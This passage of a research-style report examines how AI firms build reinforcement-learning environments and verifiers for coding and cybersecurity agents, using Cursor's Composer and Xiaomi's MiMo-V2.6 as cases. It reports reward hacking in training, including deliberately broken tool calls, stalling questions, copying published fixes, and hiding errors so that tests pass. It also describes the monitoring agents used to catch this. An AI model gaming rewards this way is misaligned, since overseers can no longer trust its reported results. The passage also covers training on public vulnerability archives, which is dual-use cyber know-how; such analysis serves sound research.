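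Cursor measured each copy's loss, or how badly it predicted code from Cursor's own projects, before reinforcement learning began. The copies with lower loss earned higher reward after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Rush concludes in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on Cursor's website, that better basic knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

This is close to a direct test of whether environments are the binding constraint, because pretraining increased while the environments stayed the same. If environments had been the only limit, the extra pretraining would have made little difference. It probably helped because a model with good knowledge of a programming library will solve some tasks that a less knowledgeable model always fails, and reinforcement learning needs those first successes.

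The experiment used only three levels of pretraining on one fairly small model, and it measured reward after a fixed number of steps. The better-prepared models may just have started ahead, and the others might catch up in a longer run. Better environments might also have helped even more than pretraining did, but Cursor did not vary the environments in this experiment.

The result shows that a firm can raise the limit set by an open model's weights. Cursor could not change how Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5, but it could improve the weights before reinforcement learning by training the model on more code. A specialist firm could do the same in any field with plenty of written material, even if it has few environments.

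### What Cursor had that an outsider lacks

Cursor owned the product its model would work in. A firm without such a product would have to guess which tools its agent will need, or build them first. Cassano says this matters because a model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one, and then tries tricks that earn reward only in the fake one. Some tools are also hard to describe in written instructions, and the model learns to use them through practice.

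The company also knew what developers ask for, and it chose training tasks to match the common uses of its product, including many kinds of work that public benchmarks leave out. Dzhulgakov advises other businesses to train against their own products in the same way, using isolated copies so that the model can't damage anything. A hospital or bank with internal software and a record of what its staff do already has some of this advantage over a newcomer with no users.

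Cursor also gets reward from live customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that collects billions of tokens of customer interactions, turns customers' reactions into reward, updates the weights, and tests the new version for faults before release. One cycle takes about five hours. With real customers, Cursor doesn't have to simulate the user, which is much harder than simulating the computer. Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate.

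Cursor tested live training on Composer 1.5, the model before Composer 2, by giving different customers different versions. With the training, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These improvements are useful for a product with many customers, but small compared with the difference between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.

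Live training also has to start from a good model, since people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Each real request produces a single rollout, so there is no group of attempts to compare, and the system needs very large batches to find a signal in the noise. Dzhulgakov calls this kind of training the "cherry on top". An outsider without customers would miss that final improvement but could still do most of the training.

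Real users didn't prevent reward hacking either. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, so the failure wouldn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The number of edits would have dropped sharply if engineers hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

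### Making environments from public code

Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor buys nothing from environment sellers. GitHub, where developers share code, has a huge number of projects that can serve as coding environments once someone installs the other software they need. Cassano thinks sellers can still help with awkward cases, such as checking a change to a database, which requires an environment with a working database.

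Cursor avoided buying environments from sellers, but it still had to pay for engineers and machines to build its own. It found that containers, the usual lightweight way to isolate a program, did not copy a developer's computer well enough, so it built its own system for running virtual machines. A small firm may find those engineers and machines harder to get than a few hundred purchased tasks.

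Installation used to be a job for people, because every project needs different supporting software and the instructions are often incomplete. Jain, Warner and Zhai, in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, explain how Cursor had Composer 1.5 prepare environments for training Composer 2:

1. One agent explores the project and proposes ten commands that should work after a correct installation, with a description of what each should produce.
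2. A second agent receives three of these commands and tries to get them working. It can install software, read documentation on the web and create stand-ins for missing parts, such as fake database tables or placeholder images.
3. The system runs the three commands and compares the output with the first agent's description. If they don't match, the second agent starts again. After five failures, Cursor discards the environment.

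Jain and colleagues tried this on Celo, a large blockchain project with sparse instructions. The agent had to find and install a related project. On its first try, it could not start a small test application. On its second, it created a fake user, and the application ran.

The check is fairly weak, because three working commands don't prove that the stand-ins behave like the real parts. Discarding the failures also biases the training towards projects that are easy to install. Still, setting up thousands of projects by hand would take far longer, and autoinstall should improve with each new model. Setting up software is part of what a coding agent learns to do, so a better agent also makes its training environments easier to build. But a model that got better at planning chemistry experiments would not get better at building a simulated laboratory as a result.

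A working project still needs tasks, and Cursor created some of them for Composer 2.5 by feature deletion. An agent receives a project with many tests and removes one feature, leaving the rest working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests serve as the verifier. In the web shop, the agent might remove all support for discount codes. The discount tests would then fail until the model rebuilt the feature, while the other tests should still pass.

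This method takes little work because human developers have already chosen a useful feature, shown that it can be built, and written the tests. It therefore works only where good tests exist, and it can't produce a task about something nobody has built before.

Deleted features can also leave traces. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples of the model using them. Python tools often save files of information about a program's functions so that they can check the program faster next time. In one task, the model found a leftover file of this kind, worked out its format and recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes). In another, it found Java code that had been compiled into a form meant for machines and translated it back to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

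A human programmer might do either in an emergency, and both take skill. But a feature that has never existed leaves no traces, so learning to look for them is of little use for new work. Cursor caught both cases with AI agents that monitored the training. Anyone who builds thousands of tasks needs monitoring of this kind, because nobody will read all the rollouts.

### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 compared

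Comparing two generations of an agent with the same starting weights looks like a natural experiment on the value of training on more tasks. The scores below come from Cursor's product page, *Composer*. The CursorBench scores are from a harder version of the test, on which Composer 2 gets 52.2%, compared with 61.3% on the easier version.

| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
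| Synthetic tasks | 1× | 25× |
| Cursor's share of all computing power used | about 75% | 85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% |

The 85% figure is from the product page. For Composer 2, Digital Applied (2026) quotes a post by Cursor's Lee Robinson that puts the starting model's share of computing power at about a quarter. The two shares give an estimate of how much Cursor's own use grew. If Moonshot used 1 unit to train Kimi K2.5, the total for Composer 2 was about 4 units, of which Cursor used about 3. For Composer 2.5, Moonshot's 1 unit was 15% of the total, so the total was about 6.7 units and Cursor used about 5.7. Cursor therefore used about 1.9 times as much computing power on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2, provided that it counted the starting model in the same way both times.

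Computing power nearly doubled while the number of synthetic tasks rose 25-fold, so either could explain the higher scores. The 25-fold figure also overstates the growth in total tasks, because only some tasks are synthetic. If synthetic tasks had made up most of Composer 2's reinforcement learning, 25 times as many would probably have needed far more than twice the computing power.

Cursor also changed its methods for Composer 2.5. When the model made a mistake during a long rollout, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, in this case a list of the available tools. The hint made the model more likely to choose a real tool, and Cursor then trained the model to behave more like this without the hint. It also adopted a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, for further pretraining, so the two models may have differed before reinforcement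 learning began.

To separate the causes, Cursor would have to train at least two more models, one with the new tasks and the old amount of computing power, and one with the old tasks and the new amount. Even then, it might find that the two inputs are useful mainly in combination. Cursor says that Composer learns to solve most of its training problems as it improves, so the company selects and creates harder ones during the run. Extra computing power would have been wasted without harder problems to use it on, as would extra problems without the computing power to attempt them.

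The comparison does at least show that Kimi K2.5's weights were not what kept Composer 2 from scoring higher, because Cursor got scores 6 to 11 percentage points higher from the same starting model.

Outside tests confirm that the result was competitive. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on a combination of three coding benchmarks. Composer 2.5 scored 63, behind GPT-5.5 at 65 and Opus 4.7 at 67 when each ran in its own company's harness at a high setting. It beat both models when they ran in Cursor's harness. The average cost per task was $0.44 with the faster version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Better general models soon widened the gap. On a later Cursor leaderboard, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench 3.1 at $18.02 per task, while Composer 2.5 scored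 63.2% at $0.55.

### What Cursor did next

Cassano said Cursor had tens of thousands of AI chips while the largest companies had millions, and Dzhulgakov said a cluster twice the size of the one they used would have been much harder to find. When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing power. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor (2026) named access to SpaceX's chips as the main benefit. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product became Grok Build in November but kept Cursor's harness.

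This suggests that Cursor was short of computing power and larger starting models, not environments. It is only modest evidence, because selling to SpaceX was also financially attractive. Cursor also kept making its tasks harder. For Grok 4.7, a later joint model, it used a larger starting model and a longer reinforcement learning run than before, with more weight on problems that take many hours.

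## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6, a training run with published costs and environments

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, published the cost of training its MiMo-V2.6 models in dollars, whereas Cursor described the computing power behind Composer in shares and multiples. Xiaomi also published its batch sizes, its mix of tasks, how it made and checked them, and several thousand of the tasks. During training in September 2026, a public dashboard showed reward curves, rollout counts and running costs straight from the training logs, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026).

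The larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has 310 billion and uses 15 billion. Xiaomi released the weights of both. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Pro was the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's general index when it came out, and that it scored level with Grok 4.7.

### What each task and rollout cost

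Each update of the weights used 1,568 tasks, of which 68% were coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% what Xiaomi calls context following.

According to Franzen, each model went through 30 updates in under six days, at a cost of about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, for a total of 47,040 tasks and 752,640 rollouts per model. That works out to about $56 per task and $3.48 per rollout for Pro, and about $18 per task and $1.13 per rollout for Flash.

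| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning compute | $2.62 million | $850,000 |
| Per task (divided by 47,040) | $55.70 | $18.07 |
| Per rollout (divided by 752,640) | $3.48 | $1.13 |
| DeepSWE score before | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after | 72.6 | 65.7 |

DeepSWE is a public benchmark of long programming jobs, and the scores are averages over three attempts. For Pro, generating the rollouts took 43.8% of the money (about $24.40 of the $55.70 per task), updating the weights took 43.5% (about $24.20), and grading took 12.7% (about $7.10).

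A task that appeared in two updates counts twice in these figures. The bills also include the cost of generating the all-pass and all-fail groups that Xiaomi discarded, which raises the cost per task kept.

Training used about 4,000 AI chips, according to 凤凰网's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), a Chinese news report. Six days on 4,000 chips is 576,000 chip-hours. If Pro used all of them, it cost about $4.55 per chip-hour, or more if the two models shared the chips. That is far too much for electricity alone, so it probably includes the cost of owning or renting the machines. An outsider who rented similar machines might pay a similar amount.

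Mechanize estimated that a company spends $2,400 of computing power on each task. Pro's $55.70 is about 2% of that. Even if Xiaomi used each task five times, as Mechanize assumed in its estimate, the total would be about $280. By Mechanize's reasoning, that would justify spending a few hundred dollars on a task of this kind, but not a few thousand.

Mechanize's most doubtful assumption, however, was more accurate than expected. It valued computing power at an API price of $15 per million tokens, or $1.95 for a rollout of 130,000 tokens. Xiaomi spent about $1.52 per rollout on generation and $3.48 per rollout in total. Using Xiaomi's own API price, which Franzen gives as $0.87 per million output tokens, would have produced a far too low estimate of 11 cents for the same rollout.

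The discarded groups could help explain the gap between 11 cents and $1.52. Xiaomi also interrupts unfinished rollouts when it updates the weights, and the new version of the model then has to process everything in the rollout so far before it can continue. The API price may also include little or no profit. A firm that budgets for training from token prices could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### How much of the improvement came from this run

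The previous Pro model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was the same size and scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. Its successor already scored 58.4 before the $2.62 million run began. If the scores are comparable, almost three-quarters of the rise from 19.0 to 72.6 came from earlier stages of training.

Those stages included what Xiaomi calls mid-training, in which the model learned to predict a mixture of text, code, images and recorded agent rollouts. A short round of supervised fine-tuning followed. Many of the rollouts must have come from models acting in environments of some kind, so the early gains don't prove that environments matter little. But reinforcement learning started from a model that could already do more than half of these long jobs, so $2.62 million of computing power probably wouldn't bring a weaker model to the same level.

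The gains during the run carried over to harnesses not used in training. A model trained in only one harness can come to depend on that harness's details, so Xiaomi built small, simple harnesses whose parts it could recombine, and trained on several at once. To test this method, it ran the model in three harnesses kept out of training, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%.

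Unlike Xiaomi, Cursor trained its model, Composer, only in the harness its customers use. That suits a company that controls its product. A hospital that expects to change software suppliers would get more use from a model trained like Xiaomi's.

The run does not show which input limited the gains, because Xiaomi did not repeat it with half the tasks or twice the computing power. Scores rose over the 30 updates, with some fluctuation. According to 凤凰网, the average pass rate on the training tasks rose by 25% for Flash and 12% for Pro, in relative terms. Flash, the smaller model, therefore seems to have improved more from the training, at a third of the price.

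### Where the tasks came from

Barber and Denain found that companies pay $200 to $2,000 for a typical task. At those prices, 47,040 tasks would cost between $9.4 million and $94 million. Using every task five times would cut the lower figure to $1.9 million, still not much less than the total cost of Pro's computing. Xiaomi licensed some tasks from sellers, but it could run training at this scale because it could produce most of them itself.

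It had been collecting them for some time. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier model in the series, lists 90,000 tasks for coding agents, all based on real software. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi made coding tasks in five ways:

- It took changes that developers had proposed on GitHub, with the bug reports that prompted them. Where nobody had written a usable report, a language model wrote one from the finished change, with orders not to give away the solution.
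- It collected everyday requests from its own employees, and agents wrote tests for them.
- It wrote detailed specifications with many requirements for the model to turn into working code.
- It had agents find useful functions in existing programs and turn each into a task.
- It had agents make longer jobs by adding requirements, spreading the changes over more parts of a program, and testing the combined result.

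*CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) explains the fourth method. Agents explore a program, describe how one part of it behaves, and write tests by running the original code and recording what it does. Several trial attempts then show whether the task is solvable and the tests are sound. This method needs only the source code, not the human-written tests that Cursor's feature deletion relies on, so it can use many projects that Cursor's can't.

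The result was 5,545 tasks from 3,185 programs in 23 programming languages. Training the older MiMo-V2.5 on them raised its scores by 11.7 points on DeepSWE, 8.5 on Terminal-Bench, and 17 on ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a whole program. Luo also found that results improved as the number of good tasks increased. We would expect this if tasks were scarce, but it doesn't show whether tasks or computing power is the bigger limit.

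Office work has no equivalent of GitHub, so Xiaomi had to build the work environments as well as the tasks. It collected real files and had AI agents write local imitations of business software that reproduce the originals' operations, changes to stored data and error messages. Because everything runs on one machine, the system can reset each imitation to its starting state, and rollouts don't depend on outside services that could slow down or change partway through.

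One agent plans a scenario, such as a company with certain records and tools, and other agents produce the files and databases. A reviewing agent then checks that names, dates and totals agree across all of them. Many tasks require combining several documents, so if an invoice and a ledger disagree by accident, the model may get no credit for a correct answer. Xiaomi produced thousands of these environments.

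Xiaomi scores office tasks against a list of yes-or-no items. Code checks the items with definite answers, such as a value in a database, and a language model judges the rest. Some items penalise damage, such as changes to files unrelated to the request. To find badly written items, Xiaomi looked for those on which different judges, or repeated runs of the same judge, disagreed. Judges can agree and still be wrong, so Xiaomi also had a reviewing agent compare the scores with what models of varying ability had done.

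The cyber tasks came from a public archive of software faults. Visual design tasks are scored partly by rules and similarity to a target image. Where taste is involved, a model compares finished designs with one another.

### Checking the tests and removing shortcuts

Tests for coding tasks can pass wrong solutions and fail correct ones, as Rajan's audits of public tasks showed. Xiaomi tried to catch such errors before training. A coding agent attempted each task four times. A second agent, the auditor, received all four attempts along with the instruction, the tests and the reference solution. The auditor wrote down what a correct solution requires, then judged each attempt and compared its verdict with the test result.

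If the auditor rejected an attempt that had passed the tests, the tests were probably too loose. If it accepted one that had failed, they were probably too strict, or something had gone wrong when they ran. Suppose the tests for the web shop's discount bug required a particular function name that the instruction never mentioned. Four agents might fix the bug correctly but all fail the tests because they used other names, and the auditor would flag the task.

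Tests can also give different results on identical code, for example because they depend on timing, which would reward or punish a rollout at random during training. Where a task had a reference solution, Xiaomi ran its tests eight times. The tests for the missing behaviour had to fail without the solution and pass with it every time. A test that fails at random once in ten runs would still pass all eight about 43% of the time, so this check removes the least reliable tests but misses some that fail only occasionally.

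Reward hacking needed different treatment. In tasks based on real bugs, the model repeatedly looked up the fix that the project's developers had already published. When asked to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code. In other tasks it downloaded the current source files or searched the discussion of the bug. A copied fix can pass the tests, but the model then practises finding existing fixes instead of writing its own.

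Xiaomi responded by cutting off network access during rollouts, deleting all project history after the date of the bug, and removing logs, caches and compiled files that might contain the solution. It then had an agent look for remaining shortcuts, and the agent found many that nobody had seen in training. Engineers closed them and ran the agent again. Each round exposed more, until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

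During the training run, confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% of rollouts for both models. With 25,088 rollouts per update, 2% would be about 500. Any rollout caught relying on a leaked answer had its score reset to zero before the update.

The 2% figure counts only the hacking that Xiaomi's auditing agents could confirm, so it excludes any trick that got past both the tests and the auditors. The earlier search had also missed any shortcut the model later used, so an agent's failure to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there is none. Xiaomi seems to have expected this, because it kept auditing throughout the run.

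Xiaomi could check so many tasks this way because no expert had to read each one. The checking does depend on agents that can tell a correct solution from a wrong one, which in coding they can do by running the program.

### Paying for better scores

A pass-or-fail test gives a neat repair and a clumsy one the same score, so Xiaomi spent about an eighth of Pro's budget on a grading agent to tell them apart. For most coding tasks, the grader receives all 16 rollouts at once and ranks the successful ones by criteria such as whether they changed more than necessary or broke something else.

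The ranking then moves credit between the successful rollouts without changing the total. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the discount bug pass, giving each success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The grader rates two of the successes as poor and halves their weight. The system then scales up all four successes so that their advantages again total 3, which gives the good repairs +1.00 each and the poor ones +0.50. Training still favours passing over failing, but it reinforces the good repairs more. In practice, Xiaomi also limits the scaling and recentres the advantages afterwards.

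For some tasks that the model usually passes, Xiaomi prepared scoring guides in advance and multiplied the test result by scores for the quality of the solution and of the work behind it. The model can then learn even from a group of rollouts that all pass. Easy tasks therefore stay useful for longer, which saves money when new tasks are expensive.

Xiaomi tested the group comparison in a smaller experiment, training Flash on coding tasks with and without it, with 128 tasks per update. Without the grader, rollouts kept getting longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate on DeepSWE stopped improving. With the grader, the pass rate was still rising at update 52. The model trained without the grader also picked up habits such as hiding error messages and loosening checks on users' input, which make tests more likely to pass and programs harder to maintain.

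Better scoring therefore raised the result without more tasks or a different starting model. Environment builders have to supply the verifier, so this supports the view that environment quality limits coding agents, even where tasks are plentiful. But the improvement came from computing power and a well-trained grader, which task sellers don't usually provide.

### Costs outside the published bill

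The $2.62 million excludes wages, the model's pretraining on 30 trillion tokens, mid-training, creating and checking the tasks, and any failed experiments. According to TechNode, MiMo's team leader, Luo Fuli, put the time spent on research into larger-scale reinforcement learning at almost half a year. The technical report lists 79 core contributors. If 80 people worked for six months at an assumed $100,000 a year, their pay would be $4 million, more than the combined computing bills of both models. Some of them also worked on other things, such as speech and images, so the wage bill for reinforcement learning may be lower.

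The record of the run shows some of the problems the team handled. Memory faults in the chips interrupted the training of both models. Pro's training had to restart after the grader became unreachable over the network, and Flash's after the cluster that ran the cyber tasks crashed. Rollouts in one harness were less than half as long as in the others, which made the system's forecasts of its memory needs inaccurate.

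A subtler problem with Pro's router could have ruined the model. The router chooses which 8 of 384 component networks process each token. When Xiaomi let training adjust it, the share of networks that were barely used rose from 0.5% to 22% in 20 updates. Engineers traced the fault to the router by restoring its old settings, and then stopped training from changing it. A small firm that trains a similar model could now copy this solution, but it would need someone who could recognise the next fault of this kind.

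### Passing the skills to a small model

Xiaomi also ran an experiment closer to the situation of most specialist firms, which will never train a trillion-parameter model. It used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 9 billion parameters. Xiaomi first distilled its own MiMo models into Qwen by training it to imitate their work in coding, cybersecurity, general office work and visual design. The training data came to 77.4 billion tokens. Qwen learned to reproduce 27.2 billion of them, and the rest were context.

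Xiaomi then trained the distilled model with reinforcement learning on tasks that it has since released: about 3,000 in coding, 2,000 in web design, 1,000 in general office work and 1,000 in cybersecurity. Each field had a separate training run from the same starting point, so the results come from four specialist models rather than one general model.

The last column of the table shows the share of the total improvement that came from distillation. On AutomationBench, which tests work across simulated business applications, distillation accounted for 25.3 of the 28.1 points gained, or 90%.

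| Test | Original Qwen | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | Distillation's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 81% |
| General work (in-house) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 | 80% |
| Coding (in-house) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 | 79% |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 | 77% |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 | 69% |
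| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 | 66% |
| Cyber (in-house) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 | 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 | 39% |
| Visual design (in-house) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 | 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 18% |

Distillation accounts for more than half of the gain on eight of the eleven tests, and for about 68% of all the points gained. It contributed least on SWE-bench Verified and visual design, where Qwen was already strong. The main exception is Terminal-Bench, where Qwen started low but still gained more from reinforcement learning than from distillation.

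The 18% for SWE-bench Verified depends on the harness. Xiaomi repeated the coding experiment with seven harnesses, this time using four of them together in reinforcement learning. The original Qwen scored 60.6 in one harness and only 36.4 in another. The average score across all seven rose from 53.1 to 62.3 after distillation and 65.7 after reinforcement learning, which puts distillation's share of the gain at 73%. Much of what Qwen learned from MiMo was apparently how to use tools it had previously handled badly.

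The order of the two stages also affects each one's share of the gain. The original Qwen passed 5.7% of the in-house cyber tasks. If every training task had that pass rate, about 61% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so many would probably never have produced a success. At the distilled model's 31.3% pass rate, the same calculation gives over 99%. Reinforcement learning then added 15.7 points on the cyber test, some of which may have depended on distillation coming first. To measure this, Xiaomi would have had to train the original Qwen directly on the released tasks and test how far further distillation could go without them.

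The in-house tests probably overstate the gains from both methods, because they have the same kinds of tasks as the training sets. Reinforcement learning added an average of 10.2 points on the four in-house tests and 5.9 on the seven public ones. Distillation added 23.4 points in-house and 12.1 on the public tests. Both methods therefore added a little over half as much on unfamiliar work. The only cybersecurity result is in-house, so the rise from 5.7 to 47.0 may overstate how useful the model would be to a security team.

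Even so, a thousand tasks in one field were enough for a clear improvement. That many would cost $200,000 to $2 million at Barber and Denain's prices, but anyone can now download these for free, including the cyber tasks, which carry their own risks.

### Who paid for the distilled skills

Distillation is cheap for the firm that uses it. At the API prices that Franzen lists for Pro, the 27.2 billion tokens that Qwen learned to reproduce would cost about $24,000 as output, and the other 50.2 billion about $22,000 as input. The total of about $46,000 is an underestimate, because an agent may have to reread its earlier work at every step and some rollouts would be too poor to use. But even ten times that total would be less than a fifth of what Xiaomi spent on Pro's reinforcement learning. The licence also lets a firm run Pro on its own machines instead of paying for the API.

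The price is low because Xiaomi had already paid for the environments, checking, computing power and staff that made MiMo a good teacher model. A firm that wants an agent for office work or software repair can therefore avoid most of the cost of environments, so they are no longer the limiting factor for that firm.

This shortcut works only in fields where a strong teacher exists. MiMo could not have taught another model to run a particular laboratory's instruments, because it had never learned to do so itself. The firm would also need a setup in which the teacher can use the relevant tools and be recorded. If experts can pick out the good recordings by hand, this setup needs no dependable verifier, so it is easier to build than a full training environment.

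Xiaomi ran into this limit with its own large models. After the main run, it wanted to improve them in fields where automatic scoring is difficult, such as long game-development projects, scientific research and robot control. For open-ended work without reliable rewards, it trained teacher models on synthetic demonstrations of good work and had the main model learn from those teachers. Its final results table includes no test devoted to any of those three fields.

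## Finding software vulnerabilities with tasks made from public archives

Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the tasks in Xiaomi's training run, but far more material was available. Security researchers have spent years building public archives of practice puzzles and confirmed faults, and many entries include an automatic check of success. The archives cover one part of cyber operations, which is finding vulnerabilities. These are faults that let someone make a program do things its owner never intended. Finding them is useful both to defenders, who fix them, and to attackers, who exploit them.

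Many of the tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs. Organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a program or file, and contestants must find the flaw to get the text. A computer can check the flag instantly, so every challenge comes with a verifier. But organisers often switch off the servers after the competition, so an archive may have a challenge's files but no working copy of the challenge.

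### Making old challenges run again

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 old challenges from 50 competitions into environments. They took the challenges from an archive that Arizona State University keeps for teaching. Setting up one challenge by hand took a team member up to an hour, so the team instead had an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3, write the configuration files, which took about half a second per challenge. In three runs, 650 of the 658 challenges started without errors and responded properly every time. Passing this test doesn't prove that a challenge can be solved.

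The automation was convenient, but preparing the environments by hand would not have taken much work. At an hour each, one person could have prepared all 658 in about four months.

Getting successful rollouts from the challenges was harder. DeepSeek-V3 and another open model, Qwen3-Coder, together solved only 274 of the 658. Zhuo and colleagues then gave six models past contestants' published solutions as hints, with the flags removed, and the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. The team kept at most two successful rollouts per challenge, for a total of 486.

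More than half of the environments therefore contributed nothing, because the models meant to provide examples couldn't solve them. More successes would probably have helped, since the largest model's score rose almost in a straight line as the team added recordings. A stronger model to provide examples could have produced more successes from the same 658 environments.

The team then trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on the 486 rollouts with supervised fine-tuning. It used the environments to produce and check the examples, and left reinforcement learning for later work.

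### Training with no environment at all

In *Cyber-Zero*, the same researchers (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated rollouts without any working challenges. They collected 6,188 published solutions to 4,610 challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and typed commands. A second copy, which was given the solution, played the computer, inventing plausible output for each command and occasionally giving a hint. The researchers discarded sessions that failed to reach the right flag or didn't fit the published solution, which left 9,464 simulated rollouts.

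Both projects trained the same Qwen3 models and tested them on the same 323 challenges, of which 91 are at high-school level, 192 at university level and 40 at professional level. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | CTF-Dojo (486 real rollouts) | Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
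| 32 billion parameters | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Cyber-Zero did better at every model size but used more than 19 times as many rollouts, so Zhuo and colleagues present CTF-Dojo as the more efficient method. They may be right that models learn more from real output than from invented output. But the first few hundred examples often bring the largest gains whatever their source, and Cyber-Zero also drew on many more challenges. Training on 486 rollouts from each project would be a fairer comparison.

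Either way, this improvement did not require a working environment. Cyber-Zero could do without one because thousands of people had already worked through the real challenges and written down what happened. Few other fields have so many detailed public records of people solving problems.

The gains were also concentrated on easy problems. The high-school test accounts for 28% of the challenges but about half of the improvement in CTF-Dojo's largest model. That model solved only 10.4% of the university test, and its Cyber-Zero counterpart solved 13.5%. The high-school test is also old enough that its answers could have spread. *SWE-Test* (2026) cites an analysis in which a leading model leaked known solutions on about 14% of the test's challenges.

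Newer models have surpassed these results. Both 32-billion-parameter models solved 17.5% of the professional test, Cybench. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company offered only to selected organisations, solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) retires the company's own CTF test because recent models solve nearly all of it. Old challenges can still train small models, but they are of little use for training the best ones.

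### Tens of thousands of confirmed bugs

For its cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi used a larger archive, the tens of thousands of confirmed bugs in real software recorded by OSS-Fuzz. This free Google service feeds open-source programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records which inputs make the programs fail. In each task, the model receives a program and a description of one bug, and has to produce an input that triggers it.

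Cyber tasks made up 4% of the 1,568 tasks in each update, so Xiaomi used about 63 per update, or about 1,900 over the whole run. Even if only 20,000 of the bugs were suitable, Xiaomi used less than a tenth of them. It could have trained on many more without writing any new tasks, so a shortage of tasks did not limit its models here.

A small team can also build environments from such archives. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven people assembled 69,854 environments from public vulnerability records and 9,312 from competition challenges. It also reports that the team's three open-weight models improved by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known bugs.

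Even when tasks are plentiful, the verifier can misjudge the results. A complex program can fail in dozens of ways, so the verifier has to tell whether the model triggered the intended bug or a different one. CyberGym runs the model's input on the faulty and repaired versions of the program, and accepts it if only the faulty version crashes. Xiaomi found this unreliable. If the developers' repair was incomplete, a correct input still crashes the repaired version and the verifier rejects it. Unrelated changes between the two versions can also reverse the verdict. A language model judge was no better, because it gave different verdicts on the same input.

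A wrong verdict makes a benchmark score slightly inaccurate, but in training it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts trigger the right bug, but the verifier rejects one of them and accepts an attempt that triggered something else. The mean score is 0.125, so the wrong attempt gets an advantage of +0.875, the same as the remaining success, while the rejected success gets −0.125. The update makes the model more likely to repeat the wrong attempt and less likely to repeat the rejected success.

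Wrongly accepted attempts do the most damage on hard tasks. If a verifier accepts 2% of wrong attempts and the model solves the task 30% of the time, fewer than 5% of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the model solves the task only 2% of the time, about half of the accepted attempts are wrong.

Xiaomi therefore compares each failure with the original bug report and accepts it only if the type of fault and its place in the program both match. This check takes little compute and always gives the same result. Xiaomi also writes the task description from the same report, so the instruction and the verifier refer to the same bug. The check may still reject a correct input if the same bug shows up at a different point in the program.

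Some builders change what counts as success. *Mastermind* (2026) trains a model to suggest strategies for a second, fixed agent. It gives credit for intermediate milestones on CyberGym, which has 1,507 bugs from 188 projects, so the model can learn from a task that it never completes. In *SWE-Test*, the task is to find an input that makes a real program run a chosen branch of its code, which doesn't require recorded bugs. *SWE-Test* is a benchmark, but the same idea could produce an almost unlimited number of training tasks.

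### What a known bug leaves out

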